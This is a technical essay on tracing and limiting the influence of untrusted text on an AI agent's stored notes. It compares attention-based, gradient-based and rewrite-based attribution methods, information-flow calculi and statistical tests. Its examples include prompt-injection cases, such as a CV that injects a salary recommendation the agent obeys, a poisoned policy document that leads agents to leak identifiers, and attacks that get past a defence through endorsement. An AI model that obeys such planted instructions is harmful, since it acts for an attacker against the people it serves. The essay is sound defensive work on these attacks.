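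AT2 learns to predict the results of removal tests, so it can estimate those results with less computation but can't independently check them. It can also score a model's own reasoning as a source, which helps trace descendant text. For the backup note, AT2 might trace the mirror to the interim summary instead of the forum page. The tester would then have to score the summary against its own sources.

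AttnTrace needs no training on removals. It averages attention over all the heads, with two corrections. The first reduces noise within each text by averaging attention over only the K tokens that receive the most. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, where the model seems to gather information about the preceding sentence, so averaging over every token would give a low score to a long text with one influential sentence.

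The second correction is for texts that push the model towards the same output. The model divides its attention among them, so each looks less important than it is. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attention that any one token in such texts can receive. In the extreme case, when m tokens have identical internal representations, none can receive more than 1/m of a head's attention. This could affect the figure of 80 per cent in the backup note, because the runbook and the forum page would share the attention. AttnTrace repeatedly draws a random part of the context, scores the texts in it, and averages the scores. Some draws contain only one of the competing texts, which then receives the attention that the two would otherwise share.

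AttnTrace was built for investigations after an attack, when someone already knows that an output is bad and wants to find the text responsible. It returns a fixed number of the highest-scoring texts, five by default in the experiments. This makes it less helpful for deciding whether to remove a taint label, because it returns texts even when no untrusted text had any effect.

*RTBAS* (2025) is closer to the labelling problem. It adapts information-flow control for agents that use tools, and estimates which regions of the context a tool call or response depends on. One version trains a neural network to make this estimate from attention, and the other asks a language model. RTBAS also uses these estimates to mask regions of the context, so a mistaken estimate can hide useful text from the model or let an unwarranted label spread to the result.

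Xu and colleagues show that a model can attend to text without using it, so in any of these methods, high attention to a source does not prove that the source influenced the note.

### Gradients and Geometric Information Flow

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes slightly. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be adjusted by small amounts even though a word cannot. A tester can therefore compute how strongly the probability of the note responds to tiny changes in the embeddings of the forum page.

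DAPLab's Geometric Information Flow (GIF) defines this kind of sensitivity precisely. It is based on adding a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model's next token alone reveals anything about the noise, information must have passed from the passage to the output. GIF aims to measure the mutual information between the noise U and the next token Y, written I(U; Y), which is zero when the token reveals nothing about the noise.

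Computing this quantity exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF replaces the model near the recorded prompt with a simpler mathematical channel. The amount of information that this channel carries is

GIF(τ) = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

where τ sets the size of the noise. Each λ measures how strongly noise in one direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. The soundness theorem then states that

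I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For very small noise, GIF therefore underestimates the flow by at most this error. DAPLab checked the proof with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms the theorem under its assumptions, mainly that the model responds smoothly near the recorded prompt, but it does not verify a particular deployed model.

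The theorem is "local" in that it covers only the effect of one passage in one fixed prompt on one next token, and only for tiny changes to embeddings, which generally do not correspond to any real text. Deleting or replacing the forum page is a large change, and the theorem does not bound how the model would respond to it. The theorem also does not cover influence that reaches the note through descendant text.

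In practice, the system has to estimate the score, because the exact calculation needs thousands of backward passes through a large model. DAPLab sends a small number of random test vectors through the model and back, using the Hutch++ algorithm. This adds a chance of error to the guarantee. By the published formula, estimating the sum of the λ values to within 50 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, takes 38 of these forward-and-back calculations. Ranking the sources takes fewer. On 150 tokens from recorded tool calls, the setting with the fewest calculations put the sources in nearly the same order as the exact method (a rank correlation of 0.957), but its scores were much less accurate. A system that removed taint labels below a fixed score would need more calculations.

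In one of DAPLab's examples, an agent screens job applicants, and one applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected instruction, 27 to the trusted hiring criteria and 16 to neutral text. These scores depend on the chosen noise level, so comparing them is more informative than looking at any one alone. Text with no obvious role in the decision can score well above zero, as the neutral text does here.

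In another example, an agent rewrites private notes as a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, while attention in the last layer gives it 9 per cent. The zero means only that the output did not respond to tiny changes at that point, so it does not by itself justify removing a label. Xu and colleagues show that such signals also fade when the model is almost certain of its next token, even if the source made it certain.

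GIF may have an advantage in finding omissions because it measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model did not write. For example, noise in the forum page might change the probability that the model begins a sentence about the checksum after the backup note's download instruction, and GIF could detect this. But DAPLab tested GIF on injected instructions and leaks of private data, so its value for finding omissions is unknown.

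In the main application, GIF selects the one to three most influential passages and gives them to a language model, which decides whether the action breaks the policy. DAPLab does not approve an action based on the theorem's bound alone.

### What access each method needs

| Method | Work for each note | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One pass with the full context and one for each source | Probability of a supplied text |
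| ContextCite | 32 or more passes with random removals | Probability of a supplied text |
| *TracLLM* | Many passes during a narrowing search | Probability of a supplied text |
| AT2 | No removals after training | Attention weights, or internal states from which to recompute them |
| AttnTrace | A pass for each random part of the context | Attention weights |
| *RTBAS*, attention version | An estimate from a trained network | Attention weights |
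| *RTBAS*, judge version | A judgement by a language model | Text only |
| GIF | Several calculations forward and backward through the model | Gradients |

Even the first three methods can be impossible with a hosted model, because not all providers return probabilities for text that the tester supplies. The tester can then use a smaller open model to score a note that the larger model wrote, as Kim and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B when the original is closed.

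The scores then describe how the smaller model would depend on each source. If the large model had already learned the mirror's name in training, the forum page may have changed nothing, but a small model that hadn't learned it would assign the name a very low probability once the page was removed. The scores can also understate a source's influence if it contains a hint that affects the large model but not the small one. DAPLab tested such a substitution by using Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse actions taken by GPT OSS 120B, a model 200 times larger. F1 for detecting policy violations changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. However, the benchmark tested injected instructions, which usually stand out from the surrounding text, and a small model could be less reliable at tracing a single plausible detail in a note.

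## Rewriting the note from trusted inputs alone

Any influence score can be wrong, so a system that removes a taint label because of a low score may remove it wrongly. Siddiqui and colleagues rely less on the score. In their method, first posted in 2024 and since published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the security comes from having the model write the text again, and the score only helps to decide how much of the context the model may see when it does so.

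### The tolerance test

The test checks whether the trusted context alone makes the original text almost as likely as the full context does. It uses perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a note of n tokens,

perplexity(note | context) = P(note | context)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that it was less certain. The trusted context passes if

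perplexity(note | trusted context) − perplexity(note | full context) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the system's designer chooses in advance.

For the backup note, the invented scores in the previous section gave a log-probability of −1.8 with the full context and −15.9 without the forum page and its descendant text. If the note is 40 tokens long, removing that text raises its perplexity from 1.05 to 1.49, and the trusted context fails the test at λ = 0.2, the value that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents. If the note is 200 tokens long, the same fall in log-probability raises the perplexity only from 1.01 to 1.08, and the trusted context passes even though the mirror came from the forum. Perplexity averages over tokens, so like per-token scores, it can hide the effect of a short detail.

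The test removes all the untrusted text at once, so unlike leave-one-out scores it can catch a detail that two untrusted pages share. It correctly passes a detail that also appears in a trusted source. For example, the model can take the disk limit from the runbook when it rewrites the note. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this gives trusted people a natural way to endorse information. If a university's IT administrator confirms a command that first appeared on an untrusted website, the system can label an answer containing the command as trusted.

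With only two labels, T and U, one comparison is enough. If a system has more labels, such as ones that combine a source's reliability with its age, the algorithm starts from the label of the full context and tries more permissive labels step by step. For each label, it keeps every document the label allows and applies the test. If a label fails, the algorithm skips the more permissive labels below it. This shortcut is certain to find every suitable label only if adding documents never makes the original text less likely. Irrelevant documents can distract a model, so the search may miss a label that would have passed. It may also find several labels that cannot be ranked, and the application then has to choose between them.

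### Why a wrong score does not let untrusted text in

The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the request and the full context to get the original text.
2. Search for more permissive labels that pass the tolerance test.
3. Choose one of them and run the model again, with the request and only the documents that this label allows.
4. Return the new text with the new label, and discard the original.

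If no better label passes, the output keeps its taint label.

Step 3 provides the protection. The system itself assembles the new prompt without the untrusted documents, so the model cannot copy a mirror's name from a page it never receives. An injected instruction might distort the score in step 2, but it is absent from the prompt that produces the returned text. The new text may lack something useful if the test misses an influence, and the text stays tainted unnecessarily if the test reports an influence that did not exist.

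The system loses this protection if it keeps the original text and changes only its label, because the agent wrote that text with the forum page in its prompt. In that case, failing to detect the page's influence also weakens later rewrites, because the wrongly trusted note becomes part of their trusted context and an agent could copy the mirror from it.

### The backup note, rewritten

Suppose the system goes back to the point before the agent opened the forum page and has the model write the backup note from the request and the runbook. The result would probably look like this:

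| Part of the note | Original note | Rewritten note |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Start time | 02:30 | 02:30 |
| (b) Disk limit | 80 per cent | 80 per cent, from the runbook |
| (c) Download source | The forum's mirror | The usual server, or none |
| (d) Checksum step | Missing | Compare the checksum after every download |
| Label | U | T |

The checksum step returns because the runbook requires it and nothing in the new prompt calls it obsolete.

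The rewritten note omits the mirror, and repeating the procedure won't restore it. If the employee or another trusted source confirms the mirror, a later rewrite can include it because the confirmation is now part of the trusted context. Without such a source, the model might insert an address from its training data. The label T would then be correct, since the forum page did not supply the address, but the address could still be wrong.

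### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on the labels of everything that remains in the prompt. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that these labels are given and correct. Their scheme treats the model's earlier outputs as documents with their own labels. If the system labels those outputs conservatively, the rewrite excludes the reasoning and the interim summary that followed the forum page. But search results that the page prompted would remain if the system labelled them only by their source. To exclude those results too, the system must consider why the agent ran the search, or restart from a point before the agent read the page.

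The request must also be free of untrusted influence. The scheme labels documents but not the request, which is reasonable when a user types a question. But an agent often decides for itself to save a note and writes its own instruction, such as "record how to install from the mirror". Reusing that instruction would bring the mirror back into the prompt. The system should instead use a fixed instruction, or one that the agent wrote before it read anything untrusted.

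### Choosing between clean drafts

Even if every candidate note is written from trusted inputs alone, untrusted text may still affect which one the system selects. A choice among k options can carry up to log₂(k) bits of information from that text. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies this limit to an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of n fixed categories. The sender may be able to change the category but cannot insert text of their own.

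A designer might want to generate several clean notes and keep the one closest to the original, since a single rewrite may leave out useful details. With 16 drafts, this selection can carry up to 4 bits of information from the original, but the number of bits does not measure the harm. Suppose the model omits the checksum step in 5 per cent of the drafts it writes from the request and the runbook. A system that always stores its first draft will omit the step 5 per cent of the time, whatever the forum page says. With 16 independent drafts, the chance that at least one omits the step is 56 per cent. Because the original also lacks the step, a search for the closest match will tend to select such a draft, so the forum page can influence the stored note without supplying any of its words.

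Rewriting the note until it is similar enough to the original has the same flaw, with no fixed limit on the number of drafts. Garby and colleagues describe a comparable leak of secrets in CaMeL, a defence in which one model writes a plan as code and a separate model reads untrusted data. Whether CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. CaMeL does not track information in the loop that retries failed attempts, so an attacker could repeat the leak until it revealed the whole secret.

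The four-step procedure also makes a choice that depends on untrusted text, because the tolerance test uses the original note. With two labels, the page can affect whether the system returns a trusted rewrite or a tainted text, which is one bit of influence. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can add distracting text so that no better label passes. The returned text still contains nothing from the excluded documents.

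The system can close this channel by writing a new note from the trusted context every time and storing it as trusted, without consulting the original or a score. It can also store the original separately under its taint label. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a system that knows in advance which label the output needs can skip the search and limit the model to documents that the label allows.

Even then, the forum page may have influenced whether the agent wrote a note. It might have led the agent to record a procedure it would otherwise have left out, or to finish without saving anything, leaving the system no note to rewrite. If the agent can save or skip a note at 20 points in a task, the pattern of saved and skipped notes can carry up to 20 bits of information. A trusted rule can prevent this by fixing when the agent writes notes and what they are called, for example one note with a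 standard title at the end of every task. The rule does not help if the page causes the agent to crash or run forever before it writes the note.

### How well the procedure worked

Siddiqui and colleagues found no existing dataset for this problem, so they built three. They tested Llama-2, a model family from 2023, at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. As a baseline, they asked the model which documents had influenced the answer.

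The first dataset had 128 invented documents containing social security numbers and dates of birth, with some facts repeated across documents. For each of 64 questions, the model received 14 documents, each with its own label. The algorithm had to find every minimal set of documents that could support the answer. One question, for example, could be answered from documents A, B and C together or from A and D. There were about 16,000 possible combinations per question. With both models, the algorithm found exactly the right sets for 55 of the 64 questions (85.94 per cent). The result fell to about 81 per cent without an extra step that removes irrelevant labels by their Shapley values.

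Asking the model worked badly on these records. The smaller model identified the right sets for 1.59 per cent of the questions and the larger one for 12.70 per cent. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that self-reports depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so better prompts might improve these results.

The second dataset paired 240 trusted news articles with untrusted articles on similar subjects. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 question-answer pairs about them. Only 647 answers could be given a better label, because the rest depended on the untrusted article or already had the right label. The table shows how often the algorithm correctly improved these 647 labels. Missed labels are the share of its improvements that wrongly dropped the label of a source the answer depended on.

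| Retrieval of articles | Model | Labels improved, of 647 possible | Missed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant articles supplied | 7B | 56.72% | 22.73% |
| All relevant articles supplied | 70B | 39.26% | 18.59% |
| Realistic search | 7B | 49.77% | 30.30% |
| Realistic search | 70B | 39.88% | 26.08% |

The larger model improved fewer labels, but a smaller share of its improvements were mistakes. With all relevant articles supplied, roughly one improvement in five would have put a trusted label on an answer that needed an untrusted article. The system therefore has to discard the original answer and rewrite it from trusted inputs, so that a mistake makes the answer less accurate rather than mislabelled.

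With all relevant articles supplied, the algorithm gave exactly the right label for 74.69 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 73.45 per cent with the larger. By the paper's definitions, conservative propagation would have given the right label for 81 per cent, the 2,818 questions where no improvement was possible. The algorithm can therefore reduce label creep while getting more labels wrong overall.

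The third dataset is closest to an agent's work, but it has only 40 conversations, which the team wrote by hand. In each one, the model searches the web, email or a calendar, and some of the results are untrusted. A better label was possible in 20 of them, and the untrusted source was necessary in the other 20.

| Method | Model | Labels improved, of 20 possible | Missed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
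| Tolerance test | 7B | 17 | 5.56% |
| Tolerance test | 70B | 19 | 9.53% |
| Asking the model | 7B | 9 | 0% |
| Asking the model | 70B | 16 | 11.11% |

The abstract's claim of improvement in more than 85 per cent of cases refers to the 20 conversations where a better label was possible. With so few cases, 17 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 64 and 95 per cent. Self-reports did much better here than on the synthetic records, especially with the larger model. The task is also much simpler, with only two labels and at most two documents to consider.

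The test's performance on these 40 conversations also depended on the original answer. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the model's own answer with a correct reference answer, the test improved all 20 labels. In almost all the errors they examined, the model had failed to answer the question even with the full context. The main results on the synthetic records and news articles used reference answers. A stored note has no reference version, so those results probably overstate how well the test would work on notes.

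The team measured the quality of the rewritten answers with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of one text's word sequence appears in another. When the trusted documents were sufficient, the rewritten answers matched the reference answers slightly better than the originals did, by 0.005 with the smaller model and 0.025 with the larger. When the untrusted source was necessary, removing it lowered the score by 0.34 with the smaller model and 0.31 with the larger. But ROUGE-L can overlook small changes that matter, and would score two long notes as nearly identical if they differed only in the name of a download server.

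The choice of λ is another weak point. The number of correct labels fell sharply when λ was too high or too low, and the best value was much higher for news articles than for the synthetic records. Someone applying the test to agent notes would have to tune λ again. Models newer than Llama-2, which is several generations old, might also need different values. The security argument does not depend on λ or on the model, because the system excludes the untrusted documents in every case.

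### Secure multi-execution and dual execution

Rerunning a program on permitted inputs is an older idea than language models. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) proposed running a program once for each security level. Each run receives default values in place of inputs its level may not see, and sends only the outputs that belong to its level. In their example, a script on a webmail page copies an email's text into an image's address, so that requesting the image sends the text to an outsider. With secure multi-execution, the run that may request the image receives "undefined" in place of the email, and the run that reads the email cannot send the request.

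When applied to notes, this approach separates content by trust instead of secrecy. The trusted run receives neutral content in place of the forum page, and only that run may write a trusted note. A separate run can read the page and write an untrusted note. Siddiqui and colleagues describe their method as related to this approach, but they also look for the most permissive label that still allows a similar answer.

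Devriese and Piessens prove two results for a small deterministic programming language. The first, noninterference, is that inputs a level may not see cannot affect its outputs, or even their timing if the runs take place in a suitable order. The second, precision, is that if a program was already noninterferent, its completed runs produce the same outputs as before. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, call precision "transparency". A language model lacks this second property because it samples its words, so the rewritten note may differ from the original even if the forum page never affected the original.

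According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), no method can detect violations of noninterference exactly, either before a program runs or while it runs. A system might therefore rewrite a note instead of testing whether the page influenced it. Methods based on multi-execution avoid the detection problem by changing what the program does, but they make the change silently. Rewriting a note is also silent, so an agent that reads the clean backup note isn't warned that a mirror was removed from it.

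Full multi-execution would also cover the agent's actions. If software installation required trust, only the trusted run could choose the server. The clean note would then match what the agent installed, which a rewritten note may not. But the forum page could no longer help with that part of the repair.

In *LDX*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2016) use dual execution to detect influence. They run a program alongside a copy in which they have changed the input under investigation. If the outputs differ at a point of interest, they conclude that the input affected the output. The copy reuses the results of the original's system calls where it can, such as file contents, so that unrelated changes do not cause a difference. When the two runs take different paths, LDX tracks their progress and realigns them afterwards.

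This method can find effects that a tool following data through the program misses. In one example, a variable keeps its initial value only when a secret input equals 10, so the unchanged value reveals the secret even though nothing was assigned. The missing checksum step is the same kind of effect. In tests on ordinary programs, two conventional taint trackers found only 31 and 20 per cent of the true leaks and attacks that LDX found, and LDX raised no false alarms. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that LDX can still raise them, for instance when parallel threads run in a different order, and that it misses information conveyed by timing. Reusing system calls also does not remove the randomness of a language model's sampling.

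### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues bring these ideas to agents in LLMbda, a small formal programming language. An LLMbda program can send a message to a model, receive the response and run any code in it. It can also "fork" a conversation, which means working in a temporary copy and then discarding it. Each value, each conversation and the program's current position has a label. If the program chooses a branch based on an untrusted value, everything it computes in that branch becomes untrusted.

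Under these rules, an agent can write a trusted note without a separate influence test. It forks the conversation before opening the forum page, handles the page in the copy, and writes the note in the original conversation. The note is trusted because the original conversation never contained the page. If the program compares several trusted drafts with an untrusted note and picks the closest, the selected draft becomes untrusted because the choice depended on an untrusted value. If an untrusted value determines whether the program asks for a note in the trusted conversation, the language stops the program before it can add the request.

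The main theorem covers every program in the language that does not use endorsement, including agents that write and run their own code. Suppose two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs. If both are certain to finish, each possible trusted result has the same probability in both. This guarantee suits language models better than a guarantee of identical outputs because it allows for random sampling. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean. Assuming that the model's responses have the distribution used in the proof, they also proved that their interpreter, which runs the agents and calls the model, follows the rules of the language.

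The guarantee is weaker for runs that may never finish. Suppose that a clean note includes the checksum step with probability 0.9. The theorem allows a program in which a hostile page stalls every run whose note includes the step. Untrusted text would not have changed the wording of any draft, but 90 per cent of runs would produce nothing and the other 10 per cent would produce notes without the step. An outer loop that restarted stalled runs would eventually store a note without the step. Garby and colleagues prove that the difference between the two distributions is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.45 here. A low rate of stalled runs therefore limits this effect, unless the system retries until it gets a note.

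Endorsement creates a larger exception. It lets a program relabel an untrusted value as trusted, and a reviewer can find each place where the program does so. Once a program uses endorsement, the theorem still protects secrets but no longer guarantees that trusted results are free of untrusted influence. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, an attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. Disabling endorsement blocked this attack but also reduced completed tasks from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The confidence intervals are wide, but some of the tasks do require the agent to act on an untrusted file's contents. Similarly, if a repair works only with the forum's mirror, a note rewritten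 from the request and the runbook can't include the mirror's address.

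## Comparing the original note with the regenerated one

Suppose the system has rewritten the backup note from the request and the runbook, and the new note includes the checksum step that the original lacks. The forum page may explain the difference, but the model might also include the step in some notes and omit it from others when given the same context. A tester has to find out how much the notes vary by chance before attributing the difference to the page.

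### Why notes differ by chance

Most of the variation comes from sampling, since the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An early choice affects everything after it, so two notes from the same context can have different sentences in a different order.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the rounding errors that Shah mentions can still change the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the size of each group of requests, or batch, affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the last digit of the result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the text then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar variation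 across types and numbers of processors, which almost disappeared when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes another remedy, software that produces identical outputs whatever the batch. Someone who runs their own model can use these remedies, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

Even with a perfectly repeatable model, a difference between the two notes would not be conclusive, because harmless changes to a prompt also change the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 per cent, a difference well within chance. The first figure alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier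 study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were still significant after this kind of comparison. Their method can still detect effects, and it found gender bias in a task where they expected it, classifying people's occupations from short biographies.

A test of the backup note therefore needs a control, such as deleting an irrelevant document about as long as the forum page. If deleting the page changes the notes no more than deleting that document does, the page's content probably had no special effect. This may not be enough to remove a taint label, because a strict policy would count the page as an influence even if it changed the note only by making the context longer.

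### Comparing groups of notes

The remedy for chance variation is to generate several notes with the page and several without it, then check whether the two groups differ more than notes within a group do. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this into a permutation test, which here would work as follows:

1. Generate k notes from the full context and k from the trusted context.
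2. Measure the similarity of every pair of notes within the first group, and of every pair with one note from each group.
3. Calculate a single number, T, for how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Mix all 2k notes together, divide them at random into two new groups of k, and calculate T again.
5. Repeat step 4 B times and count how often the shuffled T is at least as large as the real one.

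p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

If the page has no effect, groups made by shuffling the notes between contexts should differ about as much as the real groups. A small p means the real groups differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones. The tester shuffles whole notes rather than individual similarity scores, because scores that share a note are not independent. Shuffling requires no further calls to the model, which are normally the main expense.

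The same test works for a single feature of the note. Suppose the checksum step appears in 1 of 10 notes written with the forum page and in 9 of 10 written without it. Of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 notes into two groups of ten, only 202 produce a difference at least this large, so p is about 0.001. The start time might appear in 8 notes with the page and 9 without. Every possible division produces a difference at least that large, so p is 1 and the data show no sign of an effect.

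A large p is weak evidence that the page had no influence. If 3 of 10 notes omitted the checksum step with the page and none did without it, p would be 0.21, even though the page might be causing almost a third of the notes to omit the step. Rauba and colleagues also warn that a similarity-based test can detect only differences that the chosen measure captures. The test describes the notes the agent tends to write, so it cannot show for certain whether the page affected the one the agent stored.

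### Pairing runs with shared random numbers

A tester can remove much of the chance variation by using the same random numbers in both contexts. One way to do this is the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible next token v, the software draws a random number G from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the v that maximises log P(v | context) + G(v)

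*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a proof that this selects each token with exactly its usual probability. All the randomness is in the G values, which do not depend on the context, so they can be reused when the context changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating alternative versions of students' writing, records the G values, changes the model's input, and reuses the values. For the backup note, the tester would remove the forum page and its descendant text while keeping the G values. If this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the two notes will be identical.

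Suppose the model has only two options at a step, and removing the page lowers the probability of one of them from 0.90 to 0.88. With separate random numbers, the two runs choose different options about 20 per cent of the time, almost entirely by chance. With shared numbers, they differ 2 per cent of the time, which is exactly the change in probability and the lowest rate that any way of pairing the runs could achieve. According to *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024), the highest possible rate of agreement is 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With more than two options, the Gumbel method can fall short of this limit.

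*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared random numbers to compare two models, and analyses how far their results then vary together. The variance of the difference between two results X and Y is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

so the more closely they vary together, the fewer runs a tester needs to see a real difference.

Pairing works best up to the first word that differs. After that, each run continues from a different text, and the same random numbers may apply to unrelated choices, so one changed word near the start can make the rest of the two notes look unrelated. A deep replay has the same problem on a larger scale, since the agent may take entirely different steps. The tester also needs control over the sampling software and a record of the random numbers used to write the original note, or the seed that generated them. With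 that record, they can ask how this particular note would have turned out without the page. The answer still depends partly on the sampling method, because another method could turn the same probabilities and seed into different words.

### What no difference in n runs can show

Suppose that a tester makes n independent comparisons and finds no difference in any of them. If a difference occurs with probability p each time, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

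(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For small n the approximation is slightly too high, so the table gives exact values:

| Comparisons with no difference | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if ten pairs all match, the page could still be changing as many as one note in four. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 matching pairs, which is a lot of work for one note.

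The meaning of the bound depends on what the tester counts as a difference. If 300 pairs of notes with shared random numbers match word for word, the total variation distance between the two distributions of notes is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That would be strong evidence, but a long note will rarely match every time, because removing a page shifts at least a few probabilities. A tester could instead count only pairs that name different download servers, but the bound would then cover only changes of server.

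The calculation also assumes that the difference never appears by chance. This assumption fails for a missing checksum step if the model sometimes omits the step anyway. The tester then has to compare two rates, which takes far more runs. If the model omits the step in 5 per cent of notes without the page and 6 per cent with it, the tester needs roughly 8,000 notes from each context to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

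The result applies only to this page, this task and this version of the model, however many runs are done, so another forum page needs a separate test.

### Which measures notice the mirror and the missing step

The simplest way to measure how far two notes differ is word overlap, as in the ROUGE-L scores that Siddiqui and colleagues used, but this can make a harmless rewording look much worse than a dangerous change. If a 200-word backup note changes only in the name of the download server, its score is 0.995, where 1 means identical. Adding a ten-word sentence about the checksum gives 0.98. But "Keep disk use under 80 per cent" and "Do not let the disk fill beyond 80 per cent" score only 0.47, although they give the same instruction.

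Embedding similarity handles rewording better. A model gives each note a single embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Rauba and colleagues use this measure in their test. But both versions of the backup note are about the same subject, so a difference of one server name or one sentence probably changes the embedding very little. Comparing the notes sentence by sentence would help, because the checksum sentence would have no close match in the original.

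Claim-by-claim entailment is more precise. The tester splits each note into single claims and uses a language model to judge whether the other note supports each one. Checking only the original note's claims would miss the omitted checksum step, because the original contains no claim about it. The tester also has to check whether the original supports each claim in the regenerated note.

| Part of the note | Word overlap | Embedding of the whole note | Original's claims checked against the new note | New note's claims checked against the original |
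|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Start time, unchanged | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| (b) Disk limit, unchanged | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| (c) Mirror replaced by the usual server | Score of 0.995 | Probably a very small change | Detected | Detected if the new note names a server |
| (d) Checksum step missing from the original | Score of 0.98 | Probably a small change | Missed | Detected |

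The table assumes that the notes are otherwise worded identically. In practice they won't be, and ordinary differences in phrasing would hide the small changes in the first two columns. Claims also come and go by chance, so the tester should count how often each one appears in each group and apply the permutation test to the counts. A model that judges entailment may miss a one-letter difference between two server addresses. It is safer to extract names, numbers, addresses and commands and compare them exactly.

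### Comparing what later agents do

A tester can find out which differences matter by giving each note to later agents and comparing their behaviour. Even a precise list of differences does not show this. For the backup note, the tester starts the supervising agent many times on a copy of the server where the backup has failed. Half the runs use notes written with the forum page and half use notes written without it. The tester then counts how often the agent downloads from the mirror and how often it compares the checksum.

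Each group should include several notes. Running the agent a hundred times from each of two notes, one original and one regenerated, would measure the effects of those notes well but reveal little about the effect of the page, since any two notes may differ by chance. The test situation also affects the result. If the backup works during the test, the agent has no reason to download anything, so both notes look equally safe.

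*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* reports an experiment of this kind in which inspecting the notes would have given the wrong answer. The team simulated online discussions that began with real posts from a political forum. In each of 200 pairs of runs, the first agent to reply received instructions to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The starting post, the other agents' instructions and the random seed stayed the same. After each message, GPT-4o mini updated a summary of under 80 words, which the next agent read along with the message it was answering. The team scored all the text from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, a hostile-language classifier, and treated anything under 0.5 as clean.

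Every summary passed, yet replies after a clean summary averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the constructive ones. A summary could leave out the insults but still describe the discussion as a fight, which led later agents to join in. Something similar could happen in the backup note if the forum page led the agent to describe safety checks as a formality.

The headline gap of 0.140 overstates the effect of the summaries, because the later agents also saw the message they were answering. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, and the average over all later messages rose by just 0.012. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o mini, the gap was 0.015 even without any safeguards, less than two standard errors above zero. The paper also reports that at least 99 per cent of the summaries would pass a much stricter threshold of 0.03. If so, the average score in the hostile runs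 would have to be below about 0.04, but the paper reports 0.085. The result at the 0.5 threshold does not depend on that claim.

Cleaning the text before the agent summarised it worked much better than cleaning the summary. Rewriting hostile messages first reduced the gap to 0.0006, while rewriting any finished summary that scored too high left it at 0.086.

### Finding the stored note behind a bad outcome

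The discussion experiment changed the source and followed the effect through the summary to the later agents. Other methods start from a bad outcome and remove stored notes one at a time to find the one responsible. They test a note's effects rather than its origin. If an agent has downloaded a doctored program, removing the backup note and rerunning the agent may show that the note led it to the mirror, but the result would be the same whether the mirror's name came from the forum page or from the employee. The forum page may also have shaped a note that has not yet affected anything.

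Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) developed Counterfactual Composition Testing for cases where an organisation blames the model for harm that began in its memory, a mistake they call the misattribution gap. In their experiments, three agents shared a document store and together wrote financial or medical reports. An attacker uploaded one document that looked like a compliance policy and led the agents to include prohibited customer or patient identifiers. When the team ran existing attribution methods on the logs of 64 such cases, one attributed the harm to the model every time and another did so in half the cases.

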